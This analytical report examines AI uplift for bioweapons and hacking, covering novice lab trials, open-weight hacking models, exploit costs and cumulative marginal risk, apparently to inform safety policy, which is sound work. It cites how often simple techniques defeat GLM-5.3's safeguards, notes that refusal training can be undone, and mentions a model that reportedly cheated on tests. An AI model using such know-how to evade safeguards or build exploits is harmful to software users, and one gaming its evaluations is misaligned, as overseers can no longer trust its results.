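The interval may still make the result look more certain than it is. Only ten people did the short-answer problems, over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. This gives a lot of data about those ten but less about novices in general. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single long task.

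On one set of problems, contrary to the trend, people with AI scored lower on average (0.534) than those without (0.582). Everyone had received the main research paper on the subject before starting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the advantage of having AI, because the models would mainly have helped by finding that information. The result is also less reliable because the task was missing an instruction and the models sometimes refused to help. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a model adds less for an attacker who already knows what to read.

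### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratories. In a written test, a participant can copy the model's answer and get full marks. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so some novices would have done better by copying more. In a laboratory, a participant has to notice when the advice is wrong and carry out the right procedure by hand.

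Scoring also explains some of the gap. In their main comparison, Hong and colleagues scored laboratory success as all or nothing, and only nine of 153 participants succeeded. Written plans earn partial credit, so each participant provides more information and a modest benefit is easier to detect. When Hong and colleagues counted intermediate steps instead, their results looked somewhat closer to those of the written tests.

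The main disagreement is about why AI did not help novices more in the laboratory. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

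Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attribute more of the failures to bad advice. They went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The task began with choosing materials and a method, which people could do entirely at the computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 12 completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, so most failures seemed to have happened at the laboratory bench.

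But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people used a combination that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29 people, compared with 21% of the 56. If all 60 had prepared correctly and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who prepared well may also have been better at laboratory work. Estimating the effect on uplift would also require knowing how often the control group prepared wrongly.

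Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection.

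The trials give this argument partial support. More than half of the control group in Hong and colleagues' trial taught themselves to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected. Yet almost nobody in either group completed all three core tasks, and the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Better advice would remove one cause of failure, but nobody has shown how many novices would then succeed. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (OpenAI, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on test scores: tests built on tidy published figures may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that fill real laboratory work.

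### What the model and the control group were allowed to do

The trials also gave people different versions of AI to use and to compete against.

| Trial | Models | Safeguards | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two chatbots from summer 2023 | On | Internet |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Off for experts, on for students | Internet |
| Anthropic's planning trials | Claude, including Opus 4 | Off | Basic internet resources |
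| Hong and colleagues | Models from three companies, mid-2025 | Safety filters off | Internet with AI blocked |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models from several companies, 2025 | On | Internet without AI search summaries |

A trial with safeguards on can miss what a determined attacker could get from the model, as can refusal tests of open-weight models. One of RAND's chatbots refused so many questions that its users went back to Google, so their results are little evidence of the model's knowledge. In OpenAI's trial, the experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, while the students had the public version. The experts' larger gain might have come from the missing safeguards or from chance, rather than from their own training.

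Safeguards made less difference in Zhang and colleagues' trial, where 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. That figure applies only to the models and questions in this trial, and it doesn't show that the same people could have got help with an openly stated plan to cause harm.

Keeping AI out of control groups has become harder because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. If control participants read these, both groups are using AI and the measured uplift shrinks. Hong and colleagues blocked such tools on the participants' devices and on the network. Even so, four control participants said they had occasionally used AI to study for the trial, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

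Measuring what a new model adds to those already available requires comparing it with an existing model rather than with no AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices planned a hypothetical virus reconstruction with Beam, a new model, and ten with Kimi K3, an existing one. The average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, which suggests that Beam adds nothing for someone who already has Kimi K3.

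However, nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The averages therefore depend on one Beam user, who scored 4, and two Kimi K3 users, who scored 66 between them. According to the report, the result is not statistically significant. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it can't show how much more people can do with either model than with a search engine alone. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models had the same limitation.

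### A rule set in advance

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which tested a model that Amazon had not yet released. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) The 527 participants had little or no relevant training. Some wrote attack plans with a search engine, some wrote them with the model, and others began with the search engine and revised their plans with the model the next day. Experts marked the plans without knowing which tools each participant had used.

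The researchers decided beforehand that uplift would count as material only if at least one measure showed a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of its scale, for both new and revised plans. They also corrected for the number of measures, since a few can look significant by chance. The 139 people assigned to biology showed no material uplift. The radiological group did, so Amazon added safeguards and retested the model until it no longer met this threshold.

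This strict rule prevents false alarms but makes real benefits easier to miss. A model that helped people write new plans but not improve old ones would pass, although an attacker needs only one of these. The model may therefore still have made a difference in biology, despite the result. The result also doesn't show that the model knew little biology, since experts rated its instructions as expert-level or better in 19% of the biology plans.

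RAND's scale runs from 1 to 9, so a 10% improvement would be 0.8 points, almost exactly the top of the interval calculated above. The field's most-cited null result therefore does not rule out a gain that Amazon's researchers would have considered big enough to matter.

### From novices to real attackers

Null results go out of date faster than positive ones. If people got useful help from a model in 2025, they can probably get at least as much from its successors, but a model's failure to help is weak evidence that the next one will fail too. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. GPT-5 came out when the trial was three quarters over, so participants did most of their work with older models.

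Novices are also an imperfect stand-in for the people who might attempt an attack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes lone attackers, who gain mainly information and help with problems, from organised groups, which can pool skills and equipment to use that information. Governments and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but a small improvement could still matter more for them. Insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider.

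Trials with novices could therefore miss the people whom AI helps most. A forum discussion of Active Site's results, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, included a suggestion to recruit doctoral students or researchers with a few years' experience instead. OpenAI's trial included experts, but only for written work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

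A reliable measure of uplift would still have to be converted into a risk of attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future version of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. An attacker needs more than laboratory skill, so a smaller rise in risk than in skill is plausible. However, forecasters had expected 27% of the people with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks in the original trial, and only 5.2% and 6.6% did.

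## Hacking ability in 2026: a test of the argument as models improve

Hacking is easier to test than biology because an AI model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. Events in 2026 also provided something like a natural experiment for the argument about substitute routes. Anthropic held back a model because it was so good at hacking, and within five months a Chinese company had released a model with some of the same abilities for anyone to download. These events show how long a substitute took to appear and what defenders did in the meantime. They also test the early-2024 judgement that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, which depended on better models not dramatically shifting the balance between attack and defence.

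### From a restricted model to a downloadable one

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to do something the software should not allow. Anthropic expected this ability to spread to other models and make damaging attacks much easier. It therefore did not release Mythos Preview generally, but gave it to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software first. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

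OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rivaled Mythos Preview almost immediately. On the hardest tasks in one set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, Digital Today reports. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards. Axios, in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), also reported that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models. Their methods are a good substitute for a company with a security team, but an attacker who lacks the researchers' skill can't use them.

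On June 16 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 with open weights. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that the model rivalled leading American models as an agent and cost roughly half as much to run. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3 a month later and scheduled the release of its weights for late July.

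Z.ai then held back a model of its own, GLM-5.3, which it announced on August 14 and had trained to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. The company judged the model so capable that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks of security work and gave access only to selected partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

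Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights, and users can undo it.

### How close the open models came

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July, after running the downloaded model on its own servers. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and awards points for how much control its exploits gain. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points and Mythos Preview 57.2%. On difficult puzzles from a hacking-training site, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

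CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Its scores therefore show how GLM-5.2 compares with a closed model whose safeguards an attacker has already defeated. GLM-5.2 still had its own refusals, which depended on how a request was worded. It refused most openly malicious requests, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose.

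The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better, scoring 32% on ExploitBench compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. (GLM-5.2's score differs by almost three points between the two reports, so small gaps on this test mean little.) The testers also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so this is evidence about small, poorly protected networks.

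GLM-5.3 seems to have closed much of the remaining gap in producing working attacks. In Anthropic's tests, it succeeded in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic sells closed models and stands to benefit if open ones are seen as dangerous, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits.

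Long attacks are harder than single exploits. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 scenarios based on real incidents, which required it to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In Irregular's earlier tests, GLM-5.2 often managed the early stages of such scenarios but completed none (*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

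Succeeding "at least once" is more useful to an attacker working on a private copy than to one on a live network, as was true of the repeated tries in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests.

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Code that the model had memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, since a model that has memorized the original can spot what has changed. Closed models did this too. Tests built on public code may therefore overstate how well any of these models would find flaws in software that was not in their training data, though they may still rank the models correctly.

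Several groups have converted such scores into a lag, the time since closed models first performed as well.

| Tester | Open-weight model | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several sets of hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Hacking ability overall | About 4 months |
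| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | An index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the lag at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The last row is from *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI.

A four-month lag would put open models in August level with Mythos Preview, from April, but Epoch AI's estimate of six or seven months for hacking would put them level with models from January or February. On that estimate, GLM-5.3 was not yet a full substitute for Mythos Preview, and an open model that was would have been due in October or November. Anthropic's 12% and 14% suggest that an open substitute already existed for building exploits. Both findings can be right, because a model may catch up on one skill months before the rest. Epoch AI also found an average lag of only four months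 on its index of general ability, so an open model's general scores may make it look closer in hacking than it is.

According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to further training. If so, two months of extra training took the model from completing none of Irregular's long attacks to completing three. Anyone who judged GLM-5.2 only by its abilities at release in June would have missed this potential. OpenAI tried to avoid that mistake with gpt-oss by training it for hacking before release. Few attackers could afford the training Z.ai did, but a government could have done it starting from the GLM-5.2 weights.

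### The price of breaking Firefox

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) measured what a real attack costs, which test scores don't show. Their study for Epoch AI, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to exploit the Firefox browser's patch gap, the period when a fix is public but users haven't received it yet. The model built working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. If a user just visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

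Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including experiments and preliminary tests. An attacker's cost depends on how much of that work they would have to repeat. Spread over six versions, $100,000 comes to more than $16,000 each, which would deter many lone criminals, but spread over a hundred later attacks it adds $1,000 to each. The preparation has to happen only once if whoever does it shares or sells it, as people already share modified models on Hugging Face.

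Epoch spent about as much on Chrome and never succeeded, though the researchers warn that better instructions or a stronger model might change this. They give the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI planned to publish in early November. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026) reports a conflicting result, saying Anthropic got a reliable attack on Chrome from a smaller version of GLM-5.3 for $20.40. That page is a machine-written summary of another outlet's article, so the figure may be inaccurate, and Epoch and Anthropic may have given the model different tasks.

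Safeguards added nothing to the price, because neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model stopped the work, which Epoch presented as a security exercise. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past those of the protected Claude models they tested. These percentages hardly matter for someone with a private copy, but they matter more for people who rent access because they can't run such a large model themselves.

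Calculating marginal uplift from the $1,000 figure requires knowing what the same job would cost without GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues say that few attackers could do it before, because it took considerable time and expertise or special access to a frontier model. That claim is plausible but doesn't include a price. The saving may be small for a government with its own exploit writers, while a criminal group with money but no such staff might save nearly the whole cost.

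Open models have made routine hacking work cheaper too. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Because neither model failed on these tasks, the figures are costs per success and aren't distorted by failed attempts. But they leave out every task that the open model didn't solve every time. A saving of about $9 a task matters little to somebody planning one break-in, but over 10,000 tasks it comes to about $90,000.

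### What defenders did with the head start

Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about six weeks, according to the May 22 update *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found roughly 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them high or critical, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as a comparable scan with an earlier Claude model had found two versions before.

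Repairs went much more slowly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that by May 22 Anthropic had told the maintainers of 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, and could confirm that they had fixed 97 of them. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had replaced finding them as the limit on progress.

The Alliance also misleadingly describes the 97 as less than 1% of everything the programme found. The 97 counts only fixes for flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers, and Mozilla alone fixed nearly three times as many. Companies that scanned their own private code could repair it without appearing in either count. The fairer figure is 97 of 1,596, or 6%, though some maintainers had probably received their reports only days earlier and had little time to fix the flaws.

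The GLM-5.3 weights were planned for release in late August, 143 days after April 7. If maintainers had kept up their pace from the 45 days between April 7 and May 22, they would have fixed about 300 of the 1,596 flaws by then, roughly a fifth. At that pace, Z.ai's two-week delay allowed time for about 30 more fixes. The actual pace may well have picked up as more people joined in, or slowed as the reports piled up. Two weeks may be useful for testing a model's safeguards, but it is too short for the world's software to get much safer.

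Fixes also differ in value. A fix prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw, and only once users install it. Mythos Preview probably found some flaws that no attacker would have found for years. It may also have found many of the flaws that GLM-5.3 would find first, since models trained on the same public code could find similar flaws, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of the overlap.

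Fixes can even help attackers for a while. Ament and colleagues point out that a published fix shows where a flaw was, so the many fixes from programmes like Glasswing give attackers more flaws to exploit until users update. Mozilla was among the defenders helped most in the spring, but in the autumn an open-weight model still successfully attacked every Firefox version that Epoch tried. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed an unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it and Mozilla fixed it on October 27, which should make the next attack harder.

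The remedy is mostly to release fixes faster. Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week, while Epoch's attacks took under two days. The researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. A company that does this benefits more from any head start, because attackers learn less from its fixes.

### Whether withholding still matters

Some people conclude that restricting such models is a waste of effort. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping them from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should prepare for a world where everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their own desk. It says they should spend less effort on mandatory guardrails and export bans and more on securing government and private systems.

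This forecast may be right, but it proves less as an argument against withholding, because Anthropic didn't need Mythos Preview to stay unmatched forever. Fasano and colleagues describe the aim as a head start. In the cost model, the benefit of waiting depends on the lead time and on what happens during it, and five months is shorter than anyone would like but well above zero. The Lawfare advice also needs such a period, because securing systems takes months and is easier if defenders have the strong model and attackers don't.

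The case for withholding gets weaker as the lag before attackers have the same tools shrinks. If the lag falls from eight months to five and defenders keep making repairs at the same rate, they complete three-eighths fewer repairs in that time. The case also gets weaker if a substitute appears early. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and anyone could use it.

How much misuse Anthropic prevented by withholding Mythos Preview depends on what it would otherwise have done. If it had sold access through an API with safeguards, attackers would have gained a model roughly as strong as GPT-5.5, which also has safeguards. The added risk might have been modest, mainly from jailbreaks and from Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits (57.2% against GPT-5.5's 40.7% in CAISI's tests). If Anthropic had published the weights, attackers would have gained the same ability with no safeguards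 and no record of what they did, at a time when the best open model was far behind. GPT-5.5 is a fair substitute for Mythos Preview behind a safeguarded API, but a poor one for its open weights. People who say that withholding achieved nothing tend to be thinking of an API release, while those who call it essential tend to be thinking of published weights.

The question also has to be asked again with each new model. GLM-5.3 removed most of the value of keeping Mythos Preview's exploit-building ability from attackers, but it did not change the value of safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, which is well ahead of GLM-5.3 on long attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published by DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models that are best at exploits. It concludes that GLM-5.3 made both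 sides of the argument over open weights more credible.

### Lambert's claim and Black October

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that a leak would have caused more incidents but would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

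He was right to treat the warnings as a prediction that events could refute. But the April leak he imagined would have given defenders no head start, whereas GLM-5.3 came out after they had spent nearly five months repairing software with Mythos Preview. A quiet September is therefore what one would expect whether the danger had been exaggerated or the head start had worked. A month is also a short trial, because attackers need time to learn a new tool and victims often take even longer to notice a break-in.

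A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, including in GitLab, a service where programmers store and manage code, and people began to call it Black October. On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had spoken soberly of a new period of instability.

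Lambert still objected to stronger language. He quoted Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic, which warned that if such abilities spread, the fallout "could be severe". Some of Lambert's critics replied that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. Part of the dispute is therefore about what people predicted, and a phrase like "could be severe" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome.

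Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, makes a more specific case for serious danger. He argues that no single task limits most criminal hacking, so who has the best exploit builder is the wrong question. In his scenario, criminals with a private model could have teams of AI agents break into networks and extend their access, with only occasional check-ins. On this view the abilities complement one another, and a model that is good at many steps could change more than one that is brilliant at finding flaws. GLM-5.2 failed all of Irregular's long attacks, so Saxe's scenario went beyond what that model could reliably do. GLM-5.3 came closer to it by completing three scenarios.

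Lambert replies, in effect, that many conditions have to be met before anyone gets hurt. In his example, Epoch's Firefox attack, the attacker still has to get people to visit the page. That effort belongs in *r*, the rest of the cost, and GLM-5.3 didn't obviously reduce it. Getting visitors is easier, though, for criminals who already send out fraudulent links by the million.

Black October is weak evidence for either side because it was mainly a wave of disclosures. A disclosed flaw has usually been repaired or is being repaired, and programmes like Glasswing exist to produce more disclosures. Lambert sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working. But disclosures would also rise if attackers were finding flaws faster and defenders were discovering the break-ins, so they need to be counted separately by who found each flaw first.

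Attacks are harder to count. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws. Epoch showed that an open-weight model can do this cheaply, which makes the prediction more credible but doesn't show that criminals are doing it. Lambert reports an uptick in hacks in October, but news reports of hacks rarely include proof of which model, if any, the attacker used.

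The largest loss of the autumn shows how hard it is to attribute harm to a model release. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The tool belonged to Binance, and the security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that none of the other steps needed AI. Present evidence therefore doesn't justify counting the $6.3 billion as harm from open weights. A new open model also adds least for attackers like North Korea's hackers, who were stealing cryptocurrency long before GLM-5.3.

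We can infer less from the absence of proven cases for open models than for closed ones. Saxe cites two criminal or espionage campaigns that used AI agents, and the public knows about both because Anthropic documented them. Nobody can publish such a report about a copy of GLM-5.3 on a private server. If criminals were using it heavily, the first sign might be a rise in successful break-ins with no obvious cause, which investigators would struggle to distinguish from the effects of other models released that year.

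## Small additions that accumulate

When many models come out in a year, each may add little risk while together they add a great deal, because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. This baseline drift can happen even if every developer measures its own model's added risk correctly.

### Ten releases at 5% each

Suppose again that email fraudsters cheat 10,000 people a year, and that each new model raises the current number by 5%.

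| Release | Victims a year before it | Victims it adds | Increase over the last baseline | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 5% |
| 10th | 15,513 | 776 | 5% | 63% |
| 20th | 25,270 | 1,263 | 5% | 165% |

If each release increases the number of victims by 5%, then after *n* releases the number is 1.05ⁿ times what it was at the start. It more than doubles by the fifteenth release, but a reviewer who compares each model only with the previous one sees a 5% increase every time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth and calls it bad policy to judge each open-weight release against the last one.

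Each release also adds more victims than the one before, even though the increase stays at 5%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A limit of 500 extra victims per release would have stopped the second model, which adds 525. But twenty releases that each add exactly 500 would still double the total.

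The forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can stay under any limit on the risk added by a single release by making smaller releases more often. Risk also adds up across developers. In the post's example, ten companies each add 1% in a month, which raises the risk by about 10%. If they kept this up for a year, the risk would rise by 230%, compared with 13% if only one company did it.

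Small additions accumulate only if each new model improves on what attackers can already use. If attackers need only one model, a hundred copies of an existing one add nothing. But suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time with a web search, and each of ten successive models raises the best available rate by 3 percentage points. Attackers then succeed 40% of the time, and the 30-point increase is as large as if it had happened in one step that everyone noticed.

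Small steps are also hard to detect. Active Site's laboratory trial with novices would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. A series of such trials, each comparing a new model with its predecessor, could show no significant difference every time while the models became far more helpful. A trial comparing the newest model with the oldest would be more likely to detect the change.

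### The boiling frog

In the main *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, Bengio and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water because it doesn't notice the change. They described a high-level consensus in favour of using marginal risk as a measure and said that it helps keep restrictions in proportion to the danger. But they wanted companies or regulators to set a stable level of tolerable risk first, because a series of small additions could otherwise lead someone to unintentionally release an unacceptably dangerous technology.

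In its section on open-weight models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one even when each looks acceptable. The section no longer includes the frog analogy or the advice to set a tolerable level of risk first. It describes comparing a release with what already exists as one possible approach, which is complex in practice.

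Z.ai and Concordia AI repeat the warning in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They set red lines for unacceptable outcomes and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the right threshold for release. But such a review could bring the drift back if developers raised the threshold whenever the general level of ability rose. Under the framework, a model well below the best closed ones also needs only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation. As closed models improve, a model with the same abilities could need intensive testing one year and only light testing the next.

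Comparing new systems with existing ones doesn't have to let risk build up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions a principle from European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If each new system adds no risk, the total stays the same. But AI developers who use marginal risk usually allow a small increase. New railway systems also often replace old ones, while old open-weight models stay in circulation.

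### Two developers with the same excuse

A different problem arises when each release really would add nothing, given the others. Suppose that either of two models would let criminals do 100 units of damage, and that having both would let them do no more. Developer A can truthfully say that its release adds no damage if B also releases, and B can say the same if A releases. If both release, each one's added risk is zero given the other, even though the models let criminals do 100 units of damage.

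The developer that goes first has to predict whether the other will release. If A is 90% sure that B will release anyway, its own release adds an expected 10 units of damage. If A's model also brings 20 units of benefit that nothing else would, A will release it. At 70%, the expected damage is 30 units, so A will hold back. B can reason the same way, so both may release or both may hold back, each because it expects the other to do the same. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take competitors' expected models into account, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

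Several companies' safety policies leave room for this reasoning. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) say that a company's model adds no harm beyond that of a rival's equally capable, dangerous model only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Some harms don't depend on attackers. For example, if one model gives bad medical advice, a second model that does the same exposes more people to it.

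They compare the excuse to that of an asbestos mine. A worker has jobs at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. If none of the mines protects its workers, each can say that the other four would have caused the illness anyway. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold all five liable.

A comment under *marginal risk is bs* gives an example about AI that could kill everyone. It assumes each developer has an 80% chance of building such a system, and whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. With three developers, the chance of disaster is 89.3%, compared with 86.4% with two and 72% with one. Any one of the three can therefore say that leaving would reduce the risk by only 2.9 percentage points. These contributions total less than 9 points, so if each developer answers only for its own, no developer answers for the remaining 80-plus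 points.

### Bandits, torturers and poisoners

The excuse is older than AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) opens with a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if the country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else would do the job anyway.

Glover thought that an act which truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but that people often mistake a small difference for none, according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course summary of the paper. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. The villagers lose their whole lunches again, but because nobody could taste the loss of a single bean, the bandits leave "pleased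 to have done no harm", as Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover.

Glover answered by dividing the harm among the bandits instead of rounding each share down to zero. Each bandit took 100 of the 10,000 beans, which is one whole lunch. On this view, a developer whose model adds 5% is responsible for that 5%, even if it is small compared with the total.

This doesn't settle the case of the two interchangeable models. Glover distinguished harms that build up gradually from outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as an election, where extra votes for a candidate who already has a majority change nothing. A second model that adds nothing is like one of those extra votes, so Glover's view supports the reply "someone else will" here, if the reply is true. He would first look for side effects. A party that loses votes may look like a lost cause and then lose more, and a release may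 similarly persuade a third developer to stop holding back. Glover also considered the danger that people who accept the reply will use it to rationalise terrible behaviour.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejected the assumption that only the effects of a single act can make it wrong. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit's explanation is that they acted wrongly because they harmed the victim together, so neither is excused by the fact that his own shot made no difference.

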